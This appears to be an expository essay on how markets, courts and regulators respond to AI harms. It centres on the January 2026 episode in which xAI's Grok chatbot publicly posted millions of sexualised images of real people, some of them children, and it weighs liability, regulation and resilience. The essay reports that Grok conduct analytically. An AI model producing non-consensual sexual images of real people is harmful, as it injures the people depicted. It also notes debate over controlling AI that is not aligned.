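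A language model made these choices in place of managers, so they are weak evidence about real firms. The simulation also can't show whether insurance makes firms more careful, because Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant. If each firm that used AI did the same amount of harm in both cases, the extra adoption would raise total harm by about 13%. Insurers would have to cut the harm per firm by about 11% to bring the total back to where it was. Whether slower adoption is good or bad therefore depends on how much harm the extra uses would do, which insurers say they can't yet estimate.

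## When private restraint is not enough: the arguments for and against regulation

Third-party harm is harm to someone who is not a customer of the firm whose model was involved. Sexual deepfakes of real people are one of the clearest cases, because the person shown has usually never dealt with the company that built the model. In January 2026 a large company let its chatbot produce such pictures in public, and the following weeks showed how customers, business partners and regulators respond when a firm does little to protect third parties.

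### The Grok images of January 2026

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and at the time also owned the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo of somebody else, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and some did the same with photos of children. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and the number of requests rose sharply.

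Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images and estimated that there were about three million sexualised images, using a broader definition that included men, children and anyone in underwear or swimwear.

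The group's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats this estimate as a minimum number of child abuse images, but sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Some of the images may have been legal, since a child in swimwear could count as sexualised. Neither study could tell which of the people shown had consented.

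Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than any earlier one. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had already judged the marginal risk of such images considerable, because open models made them easy to produce. Grok users didn't have to download a model, and the picture went straight onto a network where the victim's friends and colleagues might see it.

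### Who acted, and in what order

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Musk and X | Warned users that making illegal content would have consequences |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Contacted X and demanded an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 or 9 January | X | Limited the Grok account's image tool to paying subscribers |
| 9 January | Three US senators | Urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
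| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation |
| 14 January | X | Said the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
| During January | Apple | Rejected updates to the apps and threatened to remove Grok |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation |

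Users as a group did nothing to restrain Grok. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Other events had probably drawn people to X too, such as the American raid that captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, but X saw no sign that its customers were leaving in disgust.

Advertisers had more leverage and hardly used it. Popular Information's *These companies advertised on X as Grok produced sexualized images of kids* identified 37 large companies with active advertisements on X on 12 January, including Apple, Google and Amazon. None would comment when Popular Information asked whether this worried them. In late 2023, more than 100 companies had stopped advertising after Musk endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, which cost X up to $75 million. Musk has since sued companies over an earlier boycott, so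 a firm that leaves may now expect a lawsuit. Digiday's *‘More focused on advertising than ever before’* reports that X's head of advertising claimed nearly all of its top 100 advertisers had come back. Spitfire News also found remarkably little response from investors.

Apple did act, but in private. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that the X and Grok apps both broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It later judged that X had largely fixed the problem but Grok had not. It warned xAI that it could remove the Grok app, and eventually approved a later version. Apple disclosed this in a letter to the three senators on 30 January.

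### What changed the product

X's first restriction came after Ofcom had set its deadline, on or just before the day it expired, and before any country had blocked Grok. This timing is consistent with regulators having prompted the restriction, but it is weak evidence because X was facing widespread criticism that week. The restriction considerably reduced the number of images but left the tool available to anyone willing to pay.

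The wording of the second restriction is better evidence. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Mahima Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's statement that it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A company responding mainly to its customers' disgust would have had no reason to limit the block to those jurisdictions.

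The restrictions were patchy at first. According to reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make such pictures on the morning of 15 January. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

Ofcom could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images. On 3 February it explained that the Online Safety Act, which it enforces, covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. The Act doesn't generally cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web, unless the picture is pornographic, and then it requires only an age check. Apple's rules had no such gap, so Apple could put pressure on the app when the British regulator could not. But those rules don't apply to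 Grok's website, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that still found explicit content on Grok in June.

It seems fairly clear that governments and Apple, rather than users and advertisers, changed the product. Dividing the credit between Apple and the governments is harder, because Apple has not published the dates of its warnings and was itself under pressure from senators who could write laws about app stores.

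The investigation has moved much more slowly than X did. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no provisional finding. By then, Ofcom had told X that some accounts could get past the age checks, X had fixed the fault at once, and Ofcom had dropped the parts of the case about protecting children from pornography. So the investigation had some effect before any verdict, though on a problem that had little to do with Grok.

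### Shavell's four tests

Courts offer another route to protecting strangers. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when society should make firms pay after they cause harm and when it should tell them in advance what precautions to take. Shavell's answer depends on four things:

1. Who knows more about the risk, the firm or the regulator? If the firm does, liability is better, because it lets the firm choose its own precautions.
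2. Could the firm pay for all the harm? If not, liability deters it too little.
3. Would the victims actually sue? If many would not, the firm again pays too little.
4. What does the system cost to run? Liability is usually cheaper, because courts only deal with cases where someone claims to have suffered harm, while regulators have to check careful firms too.

The table applies the tests to Grok's images and to a single catastrophe, such as a model helping somebody to start a pandemic.

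| Test | Grok's images | A single catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Slightly favours liability | Unclear |
| Ability to pay | xAI could probably pay, but most users could not | Favours regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Favours regulation | Favours regulation |
| Running costs | Favours liability slightly | Favours liability, unless the risk is large |

A company knows more about its own model than a regulator does. This advantage matters less than usual in the Grok case, because nobody needs to understand neural networks to see that a chatbot shouldn't digitally undress strangers in photos.

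The chance of a lawsuit matters most here. Suppose Grok's pictures harmed 100,000 people by $5,000 each, or $500 million in total. Many of them will never see the picture, and others won't want to draw attention to it or can't afford a lawyer. If one in 200 sues and wins, xAI pays $2.5 million, so a $10 million safeguard looks to xAI like a waste of money. A class action could make xAI pay much more. Some people have sued, and Vergnolle cites a complaint that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails".

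In January the US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue whoever creates such images, though the House of Representatives still had to vote on it. The bill would help victims much more against a former boyfriend with a salary than against an anonymous teenager in another country, who is unlikely to be sued and could not pay damages.

After a catastrophe, the developer would be unable to pay the damages, and a court could not undo the harm. The victims might also struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. Developers understand their models, but governments know more about pathogens and about who might want to use them.

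The remaining costs are running costs, and whether they are justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm is an annual chance, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and rules that cost $100 million a year pay for themselves if they cut the risk by a tenth. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year, and the same rules cost ten times as much as the harm they would prevent even if they eliminated the risk. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate which figure is closer.

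Shavell thought that society should usually combine the two systems. A firm that has obeyed every rule should still face lawsuits, because regulators will not think of every precaution it could have taken.

### Harms that are too rare or too thinly spread

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues for regulation in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, an article about rare, large-scale harms from AI. Kolt argues that markets are unlikely to deal with such harms, because the companies that build AI systems don't bear the cost of damage spread across society. Kolt also criticises regulators for concentrating on immediate problems, such as biased lending, and offers five principles for "algorithmic preparedness".

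The argument covers two failures. Some harms are certain but spread so thinly that few victims will sue, as with the chatbot flaw that cost each person $100. The victims of a rare disaster might respond forcefully, but only once it has happened, and until then customers, insurers and courts have little to react to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also discusses market failure. Developers compete to release better models quickly, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Developers also hold most of the information about their models. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. It doesn't recommend particular policies.

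A sceptic can reply that when disasters are rare, regulators lack experience of them, just as customers do. An agency that has never seen an AI catastrophe might spend years enforcing the wrong precautions and never find out. This is a serious problem, but it applies more to rules that forbid things than to rules that mainly produce information, such as compulsory incident reporting. If companies have to report near misses, the agency and the public can learn something before a disaster.

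### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Rules that forbid things are the target of a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because even its developers can't predict what dangerous abilities will emerge. To Thompson, this justified extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan first say what would make a measure extraordinary:

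- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that somebody expects and not harm that has occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. The table applies them to three measures, and its judgements are not from the essay.

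| Measure | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's ban on AI systems that undress people | No | Partly | No |
| A law making DNA suppliers screen their orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| An emergency order requiring a licence for every new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban is marked "partly" in the middle column because it falls on toolmakers as well as on the people who misuse their tools. In Grok's case, even "partly" is generous to the toolmaker, xAI, which is hard to describe as a bystander because its own account published the pictures.

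Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument against limiting access to powerful AI is that the limits would not hold for long. Inspectors could at least try to control nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and open models follow the best closed ones within months. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore need increasingly strict measures, from licences for new models to a ban on open ones and perhaps limits on where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures where they would stop.

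Another argument against regulation is that governments have overreached before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and online banking now relies on encryption. The essay also gives a counterexample, in which people accepted wider police surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

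They do not oppose every restriction. They consider testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare, and American limits on chip exports a modest one. They disagree with Thompson mostly about what to rely on. If limiting access gains only a few months, they think the urgent task is to use that time well.

### Resilience, and who pays for it

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient. When computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, governments didn't restrict access to the internet. Companies wrote safer browsers, paid outsiders to report faults and learned to fix their software faster. Tools that search for security holes far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders came to use them routinely. They concede that the change was painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down some of the largest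 shopping sites.

They propose the same approach for biological weapons. An attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These precautions also work against attackers who do not use AI.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts such measures by when they take effect. Some prevent a harmful use, some defend against it once somebody tries, and others remedy the damage. British measures against sexual deepfakes include all three kinds. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one, which should deter some people. If someone makes the image anyway, a platform can detect and block it before anyone else sees it. If it spreads, the victim can ask a helpline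 to get it taken down.

Suppose 1,000 people want to make such a picture. The law deters half, the platform stops half of the remaining 500, and the helpline halves the harm that each of the last 250 pictures does. The total harm is an eighth of what it would have been, although no single measure works especially well. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because someone who ignores the law is more likely to know how to get past a filter.

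Much of the third layer is of no use after a catastrophe, because a helpline cannot help people who have died. Resilience measures such as spare hospital beds and faster vaccine development can still reduce the number of deaths, but countries have to put them in place beforehand.

Resilience also takes public money and law. The essay's list of measures has the government pass legislation, pay for better defences, coordinate its agencies and build early-warning systems. Few schools, hospitals or power grid operators can afford the help they need. If 5,000 hospitals each needed $200,000 a year for better security, the total would be $1 billion a year. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies and legislators to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one signature.

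They count the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience, but for a hospital it is a drawback. The developer earns money from the model, while the hospital and the taxpayer pay to defend themselves against people who misuse it. This is the same externality that made the market fail. Taxing AI companies to fund these defences would correct it without restricting what anyone may release.

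Requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders, as in the second row of the table above, raises another difficulty, because it restricts firms that have attacked nobody in order to prevent an attack that may never happen. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that screening costs little and stops hardly any legitimate research, which seems right. But then the decision depends on how a measure's burdens compare with the harm it prevents, rather than on their three marks. An advocate of licences for new models would make the same comparison with a much higher estimate of the danger.

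### Whether there will be time to adapt

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the main reasons for a higher estimate. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and soon afterwards to become far more capable than people. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology*, and disputes six of its claims:

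- AI will spread slowly through the economy.
- AI progress faces strict speed limits.
- Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.
- People can keep AI under control without first aligning it.
- Policymakers can set speculative risks apart and give them low priority.
- There is no need to prepare yet for risks that are not immediate.

On the first claim, the forecasters argue that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed to hospitals and courts, which still mostly use simple statistical tools for high-stakes predictions. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals having any say. They also cite Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an xAI update in July 2025, yet within days millions of people were using it as before. The forecasters also think that a few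 users (AI companies, governments and armies) matter far more than the rest, and that little stops AI companies from using their own newest models.

Kapoor and Narayanan had illustrated the limits on the speed of AI progress with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them learn by crashing. The forecasters answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so nothing in nature prevents a machine from learning with as little practice. This shows that faster learning is possible, but not that AI companies will achieve it soon.

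Kapoor and Narayanan have since narrowed the disagreement. In the 2026 essay they say that their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs and was never meant to cover misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. In November 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement agreeing that AI far more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should require more transparency and watch for an AI company secretly automating its own research.

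They still disagree about how much a delay of a few months would matter. If models improve steadily, a three-month delay does little more than give hospitals three more months to repair their systems. If a company's AI is rapidly improving itself, its models might advance further in those three months than in the previous three years, and then a delay could matter more than any defence. Resilience also depends on society learning from early failures, which would be impossible if the first serious one were fatal. But a government that restricts AI based on a forecast may do lasting damage if the forecast is wrong. The measures in the joint statement make sense on either view, because they would help to show which forecast is coming true.

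### What regulators could do in December 2026

By December 2026 regulators had more specific powers over sexual deepfakes than over catastrophic risks. In Britain, Ofcom could fine a platform £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In the worst cases it could ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw, or make internet providers block the site. On 2 December the EU's AI Act began to prohibit AI-made child abuse material and intimate images made without consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban also affects general-purpose products, because providers must build in adequate safeguards before they sell an AI system in the EU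 (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Since August the Act has also let the Commission evaluate the most capable models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. American federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

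A regulator can have a power without using it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites still available in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge the ban, and the Commission seems to expect the companies that control access to help enforce it. Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reports that the Commission has demanded to know how Apple, Google and Meta are keeping such apps off their platforms.

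Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. The Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks its service creates. X had filed three annual risk reports. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*) and had not decided it by early December.

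Opponents of new rules can point out that a law was in force and did not prevent the harm. Supporters can answer that X wrote its own risk reports and nobody forced it to include Grok, so in practice the company was still regulating itself. The British experience suggests that a regulator can do more when it follows up. By the time it opened the Grok case in mid-January, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines (Ofcom, 2026), and some high-risk sites had withdrawn from Britain. But withdrawal protects people less than it seems to, because users abroad can still make fake pictures of people in Britain.

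### Whether restraint needs a threat behind it

The threat of a fine can change how companies behave even if regulators never impose one. Suppose a platform earns $3 billion a year, so the maximum British fine is about $300 million, and a safeguard would cost it $15 million. The platform will install the safeguard if it thinks the chance of the full fine is above 5%. But if cases stay open for years and end in small penalties, companies will expect smaller fines, and the safeguard may no longer look worthwhile. How the European Commission and Ofcom conclude the Grok cases may therefore influence many companies besides X. In September Ofcom warned other platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

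Research on older industries suggests that voluntary restraint is weak without a threat. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme, which at first had no penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were cutting their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. In the same year, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions had fallen faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They took higher membership as a sign that new laws were more likely. But large environmental groups can also shame companies directly, so the faster fall could reflect social norms as well as the threat of law.

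AI companies have sometimes held back when no law required it. Most of the large ones blocked sexual images of real people well before governments told them to, which is why a complaint could accuse xAI of lacking the industry's standard safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model although no regulator had asked it to. Companies might show this restraint partly to head off stricter laws, but conscience, reputation and the wish to recruit good engineers would explain it just as well.

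In the Grok case, one company that ignored the norm was enough to fill a social network with these pictures, even though its rivals were careful. For harms of this kind, the least careful firm matters more than the average one, and it is also the firm that cares least about its peers' disapproval. The argument for law is strongest here, and it holds even if most of the industry behaves well.

Because X decided to block images only where they are illegal, researchers could also test how far its restraint depends on law by sending Grok the same requests from countries with and without laws against these images. If Grok refuses in Britain but complies in a country with no relevant law, the threat of regulation explains most of the restraint in Britain. If it refuses everywhere, Apple's rules or X's own second thoughts must explain at least part of the change.
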